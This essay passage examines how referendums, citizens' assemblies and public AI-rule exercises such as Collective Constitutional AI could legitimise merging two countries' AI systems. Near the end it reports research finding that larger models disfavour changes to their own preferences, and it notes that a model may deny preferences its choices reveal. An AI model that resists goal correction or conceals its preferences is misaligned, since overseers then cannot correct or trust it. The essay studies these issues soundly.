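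Votes held under dictators can be meaningful. In October 1988, Chile's military government asked voters to give General Augusto Pinochet eight more years in power, and about 56 per cent refused, on a turnout of some 97 per cent. The opposition had fifteen minutes of television time each night, placed its own observers at polling stations and ran a parallel count. Members of the ruling junta accepted the defeat, and Chile held a free presidential election the next year. B's government could therefore hold a meaningful vote without holding free elections first, but it would have to give its opponents similar freedom for several months and risk losing. It might agree to this if it were confident of its people's support. If it refused, A's citizens would have good reason to doubt any result it announced.

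If B refused those conditions, the double majority would show that A's people had consented, but that in B only the government had. A's voters, however well informed, could not make up for the missing consent of B's people, because they have no right to bind them. They could still reasonably approve a narrow agreement that reduced the danger of war. For anything broader, A could insist that the merger expire on a fixed date unless both peoples renewed it in a free vote. B's government might never allow that vote, so A would need to be able to run its own systems again when the merger expired.

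## Citizens' assemblies and public exercises in setting AI rules

In a referendum on an AI merger, millions of people would judge a system that hardly any of them had time to study, whereas a citizens' assembly gives a small group that time. Assemblies have shaped votes on electoral reform and abortion, and at least one has considered AI. AI companies have also asked members of the public how chatbots should behave, and have sometimes changed their rules in response.

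### Selection, evidence and drafting

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a typical assembly step by step. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held the assembly with the University of Geneva over two weekends in November 2025.

The Swiss statistical office drew 7,000 addresses at random in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the people who received a letter, 734 filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing and free to attend for four days. The organisers then chose 40 of the 177 in a second lottery, weighted so that the group would resemble the region in age, sex, education and political views.

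This second lottery partly worked. Graduates made up 44 per cent of those who answered the questionnaire, 49 per cent of the volunteers and 37.5 per cent of the assembly. People well to the right politically made up 11 per cent of respondents but only 8 per cent of the assembly. The volunteers came from only 2.5 per cent of the addresses, and people who give up two weekends to discuss AI may differ from their neighbours in ways that organisers haven't measured and so can't correct for.

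The members spent much of the first weekend hearing from experts and two national MPs. In small groups with trained facilitators, they identified eight clusters of issues and cut them to five. On the last day they drafted proposals, voted where they disagreed and edited the final text together. They submitted 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses and an independent body to audit AI. They also objected to AI making decisions in their place and asked for limits on its autonomy. A merged system with authority over two countries would probably exceed those limits.

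Whoever chooses the experts can influence the result. A professor from EPFL's own AI centre gave the main introduction, and one proposal asked for lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as an example. Members viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the start. None of this proves bias. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and people may think better of AI once they understand it. But a government that hosted an assembly on its own AI merger would have the same opportunity to influence members and a much stronger motive to do so.

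### What governments did with the results

Assemblies have worked in similar ways but under very different mandates.

| Assembly | Members | What officials promised beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004 | 160 citizens | A referendum on its proposal | 57.7% voted yes, but the law required 60% |
| Ireland, 2012–14 | 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair | A reply to each report within four months | Voters approved same-sex marriage and rejected a lower minimum age for presidents |
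| Ireland, 2016–18 | 99 citizens and a chair | Consideration by parliament | Voters ended the constitutional ban on abortion, with 66.4% in favour |
| Ireland, 2020–21 | 99 citizens and a chair | Consideration by parliament | Voters rejected two amendments in the government's wording |
| Conference on the Future of Europe, 2021–22 | 800 citizens in four panels, then a joint body with politicians | Follow-up by each EU institution within its powers | 49 proposals, but no change to the treaties |
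| Global Assembly, 2021 | 100 people from around the world | Nothing binding | A declaration presented at the COP26 climate summit |

British Columbia gave its assembly the most power. The government promised to put whatever the assembly proposed on the ballot, so the members in effect wrote the referendum question. One man and one woman from each of the province's 79 electoral districts, plus two Indigenous members, spent most of 2004 studying voting systems. They voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates and each district elects several. In May 2005 the proposal won a majority of all votes and a majority in 77 of the 79 districts, but it failed because it fell short of the threshold politicians had set. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39.1 per cent voted yes.

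Irish governments have kept control of the wording of constitutional amendments. The assembly on gender equality wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government's amendment committed the state only to "strive" to support care within families. In March 2024, 74 per cent of voters rejected it. Some opponents thought the wording too weak and others disliked replacing the old text at all, so the result is poor evidence of what voters thought of the assembly's version. Irish governments can also decline to hold a vote. The 2012–14 convention recommended lowering the voting age to 16, but no referendum followed.

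Irish voters have rejected other proposals that reached the ballot with their substance unchanged. The convention proposed lowering the minimum age for presidential candidates from 35 to 21, and 73 per cent of voters voted against it. This is a healthy sign for the Irish arrangement, since a public that always approved an assembly's proposals might not be judging them at all.

The Conference on the Future of Europe is closer to an AI merger because it involved several governments. Its proposals included ending national vetoes in more areas, which would require changing the EU treaties. On the day the conference closed, 13 governments warned against premature treaty change. The European Parliament asked national leaders to call a convention on the treaties, but they have not done so. Citizens from every member state had agreed on a text, but each government could still refuse to act on it.

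The European Commission still uses citizens' panels to get advice. Its *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* reported the end of the latest panel in November 2026. About 150 citizens took part and made 23 recommendations, according to AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026).

The Global Assembly's organisers chose 100 points on a world map, favouring densely populated places. Local organisations recruited candidates near each point, and a lottery picked one person for each point. The members met online with interpreters for 11 weeks. The assembly showed that a lottery can bring together people who share no language or government, but no government had commissioned it or was obliged to respond to its members.

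### Official replies on AI

Governments have been slow to give assemblies on AI any formal role. The EPFL AI Center calls the Swiss proposals a working basis for academic and political reflection and mentions no official reply. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee included an assembly on AI among its 85 recommendations, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The committee repeated the call in June 2026. Its vice-chair, whose party was in government, then urged ministers to act, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

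A Brussels assembly of about 65 residents took up digital technology in autumn 2026, with AI specialists among its advisers. It will make recommendations to the regional government (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent British assembly. Campaigners want the United Nations to include public deliberation in its new dialogue on AI. Davies argues in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* that AI governance will otherwise lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash.

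All of these bodies and proposals concern advice. Even if a government accepted every recommendation, it would be choosing to do so.

### Landemore and Lafont on who represents the people

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that people chosen by lot can represent the public, in some ways better than elected politicians do. Elections favour candidates who are ambitious, well connected and good at campaigning. A lottery gives everyone the same chance, and the people it selects don't need donors or have to worry about re-election. It also produces a group with varied experience, which Landemore thinks leads to better collective decisions.

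Cristina Lafont disagrees in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). An assembly's members initially reflect the population's views, but evidence and discussion change their minds, as intended, so by the end they no longer think as the population does. Lafont argues that people who did not take part have no particular reason to assume they would have reached the same conclusions. If the assembly's decision binds them anyway, they are not governing themselves, because they must defer blindly to people they did not choose and cannot remove.

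The Swiss assembly illustrates her point. Its 40 members became more favourable to AI over four days, while the others who had answered the questionnaire heard none of the evidence. If the members had then approved a merger, their neighbours would have been bound by a judgment they did not share and had no chance to test.

Landemore's side can reply that citizens already defer to parliaments, whose members also learn things that voters don't know. Lafont answers that parties publish programmes, defend them in public and lose office if enough people object. Assembly members return to private life without having to justify themselves to anyone or face an election.

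Landemore's case for citizens' assemblies is strongest when they are frequent, because many people then get a turn and a later assembly can correct an earlier one. A permanent merger would involve only one decision. If an assembly of 99 made it in a country with 3.5 million adults, each adult would have about a 1 in 35,000 chance of taking part. Equal chances of selection matter less when the people who aren't selected will never have another chance.

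Lafont and Landemore are closer in practice than their books suggest. Lafont welcomes assemblies that inform public debate or challenge officials, provided the public still decides. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* sets out Landemore's plan for AI, which begins with a quick worldwide consultation run through chatbots and a slower online deliberation. National assemblies would follow, combined with referendums where possible. A global assembly would then approve, amend or replace the results, which would have moral weight but no legal force.

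Landemore admits that people who use chatbots are not a fair sample of humanity, but points out that the first democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. That defence does not apply to a merged system with fixed goals, because later generations could not correct it.

### When an assembly drafts and the population votes

In the two-country example, a vote on the governments' text alone left security with 64% of the resources, although both peoples preferred the citizens' merger, which gave it 24%. A citizens' assembly chosen by lot from both countries could draft that alternative for the same ballot. If it won, it would take effect only if the governments had committed in advance to building whichever merger won.

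A citizens' assembly that only reviewed the governments' text would change little if the alternative to merging were an arms race, because voters would still prefer the merger. A review helps most when the governments have hidden that their text is worse than the alternative.

Since 2010, Oregon has used assemblies of about two dozen voters to review selected ballot measures, and has printed their findings in the pamphlet it sends to voters. In the first year, voters passed a measure on longer prison sentences that one panel had opposed by 21 to 3, and rejected a measure to license cannabis dispensaries that another panel had narrowly favoured. Voters did not defer to the panels, though many had probably not read the findings.

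The opposite risk appeared in British Columbia, where Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and colleagues surveyed voters and found that many who knew little about the proposed voting system supported it because they trusted the assembly. Lafont would see this as another form of deference. It is milder than letting an assembly decide alone, since each voter could have voted no, and people rely on parties and newspapers in the same way, but the trust is justified only if the assembly deserves it.

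Luck also matters in a small assembly. Suppose that 52 per cent of a population would support a merger after hearing the evidence. A perfectly random assembly of 100 would still have a majority against it about three times in ten. Requiring two thirds of the members to agree makes it very unlikely that an assembly will approve a merger that most people would oppose. Even with 52 per cent support in the population, an assembly of 100 would reach two thirds only about once in 500 tries. With 75 per cent support, it would do so about 97 per cent of the time. But a two-thirds rule does not protect very small minorities. More than a third of assemblies of this size would include nobody from a minority that made up 1 per cent of the population. A vote of the whole population would at least include them, though guarantees of basic rights would protect them better.

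### Collective Constitutional AI

Assemblies produce recommendations in ordinary language, which someone must then translate into an AI system's behaviour. The earliest full attempt to do this used Constitutional AI, a method in which a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and trains a model to prefer responses that fit them. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let the public write the constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults took part. The sample resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region, but the team excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

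Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The team removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not satisfy, such as reporting crimes, which left 275. Software then sorted the voters into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the team multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other:

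consensus score = (share of group A that agreed) × (share of group B that agreed)

If 95 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other agreed with a statement, its score was 0.57 (0.95 × 0.60). It failed because the cut-off was about 0.72, equivalent to 85 per cent agreement in both groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule among participants. Multiplying the shares does prevent a large group from overruling a small one, but only if the software has identified the small group, so a religious minority scattered across both groups would not be protected.

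The researchers merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction. "AI should be respectful", for instance, became an instruction to choose the most respectful response. They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, and kept everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on helping people with disabilities.

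The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the public one showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other refused to answer. Its answers to political survey questions were slightly less like those of Americans than the other model's were, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because participants had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion. People's own opinions evidently differ from what they want from an AI system, so negotiators who based a merged system on opinion polls could miss what citizens wanted it to do.

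It is less certain whether the model followed its constitution. Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such a model follows any particular principle. The public also never voted on the finished constitution. The team chose the cut-off so that the new constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's, and left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

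Those conflicts are the main difficulty for a merger. Two peoples might each give 90 per cent support to "keep us safe" and to "improve our lives", and both statements would pass easily. The system still could not work out from them whether security should get 0.24 of the resources or 0.64.

Anthropic kept the final say, and the model it trained on the public constitution was an experiment. In January 2026, the company published a new constitution for Claude. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with advice from outside experts and from Claude, but without input from Claude's tens of millions of users.

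### OpenAI's survey of its Model Spec

OpenAI started with existing rules, its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries looked at requests to a chatbot on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each and explained their choices. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. The researchers had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Spec and compared its rankings with the participants'. The participants did not comment on the Spec itself.

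They agreed about 80 per cent of the time, with most disagreement over political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. This is a lenient test of the rules because OpenAI selected the requests and, as the company acknowledges, the AI doing the ranking had already learned from data about human preferences, which may have affected how it interpreted the Spec.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. One change clarified that the models may write political material for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician. Many participants also wanted political messages tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass manipulation. A large share supported erotica for adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI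 Analysis* (2025) reproduces these decisions.

OpenAI was probably wise to refuse the advice on political messages, because participants had judged single replies without considering what millions of such messages might do to an election. The refusal also shows how little power participants had, since OpenAI could take the advice it liked and give reasons for declining the rest. OpenAI also didn't ask them whether the final changes matched what they had meant. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone who works at the company can propose changes and that staff from several departments approve the final version.

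OpenAI later released the reasons people had given. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned them into about 15,000 criteria for judging replies to 986 requests. They then recruited earlier and new participants to rank new replies. The criteria predicted which of two replies participants collectively ranked higher about 75 per cent of the time, but predicted an individual's choice only a little over 60 per cent. A system could therefore match a population's combined preferences fairly well and still often go against those of individuals. Hitzig and colleagues also produced a shorter list without conflicting criteria, but warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

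### A simulated assembly

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tried to change a model's preferences without consulting anyone. It asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted utility functions to the answers. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference when asked directly. A merged system left with its default values might therefore favour one country without anyone having decided that it should.

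As a remedy, the researchers built a synthetic citizens' assembly. They drew profiles of imaginary citizens from US census data, had a language model express each citizen's preferences, and trained another model to match the result. Training raised that model's agreement with the simulated assembly's choices from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent and reduced its political bias. This is good evidence that developers can move a model's preferences toward a chosen target, but it does not show that Americans wanted that target.

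A simulated citizen can only answer the question researchers ask. The people in the Swiss assembly chose their own issues, merging some and setting one aside, and drafted their own proposals. They could also have walked out, complained to a newspaper or denounced the result. If a government falsely claimed their consent, any of the 40 members could contradict it. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise AI simulations that replace genuine participation.

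Using AI models to simulate citizens could be especially misleading when two countries are involved. *Utility Engineering* found that models' preferences grow more alike as the models become more capable. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models tend to show less moral diversity than people around the world. If one model played the citizens of both A and B, the two populations might appear to agree when they did not. Negotiators could still use simulations to find confusing wording in a draft before showing it to real people.

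### Public authorship of the rules

Participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises could influence decisions that others made. To control those decisions, they would have needed a rule that their text took effect unless a body outside the company overturned it. Neither company gave them such a rule or the power to stop a model's release.

In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes a way for the public to move from giving input on AI rules to controlling them. Abiri says company-written constitutions make a model's general principles easier to inspect, but thinks a company has no standing to make political choices for a whole society. Citizens would instead help write an AI constitution through hearings, assemblies and online consultations. The law would require, or strongly encourage, developers to train every leading model in the jurisdiction on it,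 and special AI courts would help apply it.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy, because people also ask who had the right to set its goals. Abiri means perceived legitimacy, but the argument is at least as strong for normative legitimacy, since a company that correctly guesses what people want still hasn't asked them.

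A court and a legislature that can revise the constitution would give citizens far more control than a survey. But Abiri's plan relies on a political community with shared experiences and institutions, and the two countries in a merger may share neither. Each country could write its own AI constitution, but someone would then have to combine the two. If the negotiators did this, the principal-agent gap would return at the last step.

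### Assemblies for two countries and permanent goals

Size and language need not prevent a joint assembly. According to Landemore, Meta and Stanford University ran online discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries in 2022. A merger would need an assembly in each country, perhaps of several hundred people, and a joint assembly with members from both. All three would need to hear the same evidence, from experts chosen with the help of the merger's critics, and to read the same draft, translated by people who did not work for the negotiators.

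They would also have to answer questions about trade-offs. Members could divide 100 units among security, welfare and reserves and explain their choices, which would give negotiators information about trade-offs that neither Collective Constitutional AI nor OpenAI's survey produced. The organisers could run several assemblies at once and keep them from communicating. If one group put 20 units into security and another put 60, that would show that the result depended more on who attended or who spoke first than on what the population wanted.

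If B has no free elections, assembly members from B would need the same protections as voters in a referendum there, and freedom to publish a dissent. B's government could let them speak freely about hospitals and still forbid any mention of who commands the army. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, hope that a global assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, could help the United States and China trust each other enough to slow down together. They compare the race to a stag hunt, in which every hunter would rather share a stag but chases a hare for fear that the others will leave. An assembly that both countries trusted as a witness could ease that fear. However, even if the organisers are independent of governments, members who go home to a country where criticism is dangerous can't be fully independent of its government.

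An early assembly could help if a crisis later left no time for one. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that members could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether officials respected them. Such limits might allow a temporary merger to stop a war but forbid a permanent merger. However, an early assembly's conclusions can become outdated, a danger that *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* illustrates with climate policy. A world assembly in the early 1970s might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and that climate change could wait, and governments might have kept citing that conclusion for decades. Advance limits should therefore expire unless a new assembly renews them.

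Even a well-run assembly cannot tell what people will want later. In British Columbia, support for much the same voting system fell by over 18 percentage points in four years. In 1983, 67 per cent of Irish voters approved a constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2018 a nearly identical majority voted to remove it. Nobody under 52 in 2018 had been old enough to vote in 1983. If either place had fixed the goals of a merged AI system after its first vote, a large majority would later have been living under rules they rejected.

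Assemblies may therefore be most useful for keeping the merged system's goals open to change. A new assembly every few years could propose changes and put them to the people of both countries. The system would also have to accept those changes. *Utility Engineering* found that larger models were less inclined to favour futures in which their preferences had changed, although it found no evidence that present models actively resist such changes. Before either country gave up its separate systems, inspectors would need to change the merged system's goals as a trial and check that it then pursued the new ones.

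## Experiments on whether votes and assemblies make decisions acceptable

Even the best assembly or referendum on an AI merger would leave millions of people with a result they had opposed. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept the outcome "losers' consent", which is also the title of a 2005 book on elections by Christopher Anderson, André Blais and colleagues. Democracies rely on this consent because no government can force everyone who lost a vote to cooperate.

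Experiments can show which procedures raise perceived legitimacy, but not whether a decision deserves acceptance. If officials falsified a count and nobody found out, the losers might accept the result, and researchers measuring acceptance would count the vote as a success.

### Votes and meetings in Indonesian villages

Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, compared direct votes with meetings in 49 Indonesian villages that were applying for money to build infrastructure such as roads, wells and irrigation channels. Every village put forward two proposals, a general one and one that only women chose. Olken randomly assigned 17 villages to choose by direct vote and 32 to use the funding programme's ordinary meetings. The villages averaged 2,200 inhabitants. Anyone could attend a meeting, but on average only about 48 people did, mostly officials and local representatives.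 About 800 people, or 79 per cent of those eligible, took part in each direct vote.

The votes hardly changed the types of general project villages proposed. Roads and bridges made up 59 per cent of these projects in voting villages and 61 per cent in meeting villages. Women's proposals shifted more. The share for roads and bridges rose from 32 per cent in meeting villages to 47 per cent in voting villages, and the share for irrigation fell from 29 to 12 per cent, although with so few villages these differences could be due to chance. The votes also moved women's projects into poorer hamlets, yet the types of project women chose were, if anything, closer to what village leaders preferred. Olken suggests that poorer women had gained influence over the final choice but not over the list of options, which each hamlet drew up in the same way in both groups of villages.

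Villagers were much happier with the votes. The share who said the project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher in villages that voted than in those that held meetings, and the share who expected to benefit from it was 18 points higher. In the voting villages, 84 per cent planned to contribute labour, compared with 70 per cent in the meeting villages, though plans to give money were slightly lower. Villagers stated these intentions before anything was built.

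Most of this satisfaction seems to have come from taking part. Men and women both voted on the general project and became more satisfied with it, while only women voted on the women's project and only they became clearly more satisfied with it. About two thirds of the effect on expected benefits remained after Olken controlled for each project's type, its location and how well it matched what the person had wanted.

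A referendum on a single merger text could similarly leave the governments' terms unchanged but make both peoples feel far better about them. A leader can also adapt to a vote, as the head of one of Olken's villages did. He had planned to use his influence at the meeting to win a project for Hamlet Five, whose support he needed for re-election. When he learned that there would be a vote instead, he persuaded the people of Hamlet Four to back Hamlet Five's project by promising to lobby for a road for them later.

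### Voting and discussion in Swedish schools

A vote usually comes with some discussion, and the Indonesian experiment could not separate the two. Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam (2012), in *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs*, did so with 215 students in 12 high school classes in Gothenburg. Each class received the equivalent of about 15 dollars per student, which it could give to charity or spend on itself. In half of the classes the students decided by secret ballot, and in the other half the teacher decided. Half of each group first discussed the choice, usually for about 20 minutes. The students then rated how fair the process had been, from 1 to 7:

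| | With discussion | Without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Students voted | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Teacher decided | 4.8 | 3.6 |

Discussion made a teacher's decision seem fairer to students, even though the teacher was free to ignore what they said, but adding discussion to a vote did not make the decision seem any fairer. The students' other answers suggest that this was because both voting and discussion made them feel they had influenced the decision, and those who felt this way rated the process as fairer. There was no sign that discussion worked by making them think the decision was better, which is the benefit many advocates of deliberation emphasise.

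One vote could easily matter in a class of about 18 students, but it almost never would in a country of 50 million voters, where a feeling of influence would be harder to justify. Although 215 students took part, only three classes used each procedure, so one unusually contented class could have shifted an average. But the result for voting fits an earlier field experiment by the same researchers, with 483 students in 21 classes. All of those students could discuss the choice first, and they still saw a direct vote as more legitimate than a decision by elected representatives or experts.

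### How much the result itself matters

People may praise a procedure mainly because it gave them what they wanted. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, examined this in 27 experimental comparisons, 18 about imagined decisions, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools, and nine about real money in school classes. The researchers asked people which result they preferred, then told them how the decision was made and what it was. They measured how fair people thought the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

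Getting the preferred result had about twice as much effect on acceptance as the procedure did. Winners also rated the procedure as fairer than losers did in 25 of the 27 comparisons. A direct vote increased acceptance more than any other procedure. Whether experts or elected politicians decided rarely made any difference to acceptance. Esaiasson and colleagues conclude that a reasonably democratic government that wants people to accept a difficult decision has little to gain by improving its procedures.

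The classroom experiment, which at first seems to contradict this, asked students to rate fairness. Voting raised their ratings by about 2.3 points after statistical adjustments, while being on the winning side raised them by only 1.2. A student can think a vote was fair and still resent the result, so experiments that ask only about fairness probably overstate how much a procedure increases acceptance.

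Werner and Marien (2022), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, argue that researchers should compare participation with the way representatives decide now, instead of with an ideal in which losers are as content as winners. This affects how to interpret the Swedish results. Suppose that holding a vote adds one unit to everyone's acceptance and getting the preferred result adds two. Losers of the vote are then still less accepting than winners, but the vote makes up half the acceptance they would have lost if officials had imposed the same result. That would be a considerable achievement, since no government can satisfy everybody.

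It is less certain that votes achieve that much outside schools. Esaiasson and colleagues repeated their test with 1,001 adults from across Sweden, who read that their town had either banned begging or refused to. Which decision the town made had a large effect on whether they accepted it. Whether a referendum or the elected council made the decision had only a small effect, which could have been due to chance. Arnesen (2017), in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, likewise found in two population surveys that a favourable result made a decision much more acceptable, but having influence over it generally did not.

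### What people outside an assembly think of it

Nearly everyone affected by a citizens' assembly hears about it second-hand. Experiments on how these people judge the resulting decisions use invented scenarios. In *Process vs. Outcome?*, Dutch participants watched a film about an imaginary plan by their municipality to open a reception centre for 150 Syrian refugees. Werner and Marien found that both winners and losers saw decisions as fairer when an assembly had taken part. In their scenarios, however, parliament always followed the assembly's advice, and real governments often don't.

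In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 people in Ireland for their opinion on a policy, then described a fictitious decision that always went against that opinion. Either parliament or a referendum made the final decision. In some versions a citizens' assembly had considered the policy first, and the final decision either followed its advice or overruled it.

Losers thought the process fairer and were more willing to accept the decision if an assembly had been involved. This benefit largely disappeared when the assembly's advice was overruled, and it made no difference whether politicians or voters had done so. The assembly mainly won over people with little trust in politics. Holding a referendum also increased acceptance considerably, which differs from the Swedish result on begging. The Irish may find referendums more natural because they vote on constitutional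 questions every few years, whereas Swedes seldom have referendums.

The finding about overruled assemblies is harder to interpret because every respondent was on the losing side. This meant that the assembly had disagreed with the respondent whenever its advice was followed, and had agreed whenever it was overruled. When the advice was followed, respondents might have accepted defeat because officials had listened to ordinary citizens, or they might have begun to doubt their own opinion after learning that people like them had studied the question and reached the opposite view. When the assembly was overruled, respondents had an additional grievance, because well-informed citizens had taken their side and still lost.

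Governments negotiating a merger benefit most from an assembly when its advice matches their plans, so they have a reason to avoid questions that could produce conflicting advice. They might let it choose the merged system's health priorities but never ask it whether the system should be permanent.

### Experiments on international bodies

A merger would create a common authority over two countries, and people may judge such an authority differently from a town council. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg ran a survey experiment in four countries on seven international organisations. They varied what people read about each organisation's procedures, such as their openness, and about its performance. Procedures and performance both affected how legitimate people thought the organisation was, but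 fewer of these qualities mattered for security organisations than for economic ones. A merger meant to end an arms race would be mainly a security arrangement, and people frightened of war might care less about how governments had designed it.

Like political leaders, campaigning groups and the organisations themselves can shape these beliefs. Their messages had some effect in an experiment in Germany, Britain and the United States. If an organisation's statements about itself can change opinions, so could the statements a merged AI system makes about itself, especially if it writes persuasively and talks to everyone individually.

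### An AI system that lets losers hear the winners

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help the losers of a vote accept the decision. They recruited 181 Americans online and asked them to vote on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and a strong preference for hiring domestic workers. About half had earlier spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on work. About half of each group, interviewed or not, used an interactive display before learning the result.

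The display showed each interviewee as a small figure, placed according to how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. About 82 per cent of these predictions matched what the interviewees had said. Participants had to open at least three profiles, one each from interviewees with low, medium and high predicted support, and could listen to extracts in the interviewee's own voice. On average they opened four profiles and listened for six minutes in total.

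Everyone then read that the decision had gone against them. The researchers had arranged this because people examine a process most closely when they lose. They also chose which interviewees to display so that the average predicted support matched the decision. Supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a group that was mostly against it, and opponents saw a group mostly in favour.

Among people who had not done the interview, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 76th percentile of trust. Their understanding of how the decision was made improved by a similar amount. Their willingness to abide by it rose by about half as much, 0.34 standard deviations, and the evidence for that effect was weaker. The display did not measurably change people's opinions of the proposals, so they came to trust decisions they still disagreed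 with, which is known as losers' consent.

The interview made people feel more heard but did not clearly increase their trust. It also seemed to weaken the effect of the display, which raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had done the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so took defeat harder. The finding is tentative, since each group had around 45 people, but it points to a risk in consulting whole populations about a merger. People who spend an hour explaining what a merged system should value may be angrier if it ends up with different values than if they had not been consulted.

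### AI-assisted deliberation, for better and worse

AI could remove some practical limits on consultation. Fulay and colleagues collected more than 90 long interviews in two days, which human interviewers could hardly have managed. In a merger, AI translation could let citizens of both countries hear each other's reasons, including those of people who would never speak at a public meeting. AI can also help groups find common ground. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 that members of British discussion groups preferred group statements written by an AI mediator to those written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time.

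Participants on the losing side in the American experiment said they also wanted to know who had voted which way, to read better reasons than "the majority supported it", and to be able to reopen the question. An AI system could provide the first two. Several participants were happy for AI to collect and summarise opinions but not to make the final decision, and one feared that it might change their words.

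However, trust rose in this experiment even though the researchers had fixed every result. One participant suspected that the percentages were not real but was reassured by hearing their own recording among the profiles. All the recordings were genuine, but the researchers had chosen the others to fit a result they had already decided on. They had a legitimate scientific purpose, but a government could use the same method before a vote on a merger, showing each doubtful citizen a different selection of real, likeable people who disagreed with them.

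Auditors would therefore need the full set of interviews, the rule for selecting which ones people see, and an independent count of opinions to compare them with, as well as checking that the voices are real. Everyone should be able to see the same interviews. In a country without free elections, an AI interviewer would pose a more basic danger, because the police could use the record of a 45-minute conversation about someone's life and political beliefs.

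### From a school trip to a permanent merger

The decisions in these experiments were small or imaginary. A losing student gave up about 15 dollars. Olken's villagers chose proposals that then competed with those of other villages for money, and only about a quarter of the proposals were funded. Participants could also easily understand their options, such as a new road, whereas voters on a merger would have to judge goals and powers that even specialists might dispute.

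It is unclear whether procedures matter more or less when the stakes rise. Esaiasson and colleagues cite survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States in which the procedure made no difference once people considered the issue important. They also cite research suggesting that perceived fairness matters little to people with strong moral convictions about the result. But in Ireland, assemblies and referendums helped about equally regardless of how strong people's opinions were or how important they thought the policy was. The Irish results, however, came from hypothetical scenarios. If a merger threatened people's religion or language, it would be a lot to ask them to accept the loss because the procedure was fair, so the findings Esaiasson and colleagues cite seem the better guide.

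A larger gap in the evidence is that none of these experiments tested a permanent defeat. Losers in ordinary politics accept defeat partly because they expect another chance. Researchers also measured acceptance soon after the decision, within minutes in the classrooms and within months in Indonesia. People would have to keep accepting a merger for decades, including people born after their country voted. The experiments do not show that the good feeling from a vote lasts that long, or that voters' children share it.

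Most participants lived in established democracies, and Indonesia had held free elections for several years when Olken worked there. The findings may not apply in a country where admitting disagreement is dangerous.

### The danger of a popular procedure

Officials can sometimes win acceptance for a decision without changing it. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that officials can make a decision taken behind closed doors seem significantly more legitimate by explaining it carefully afterwards. Full openness did better only when it revealed respectful, well-reasoned discussion. Esaiasson and two colleagues found that politicians won more acceptance by listening and explaining than by adapting to majority opinion, provided people believed the politicians had paid attention.

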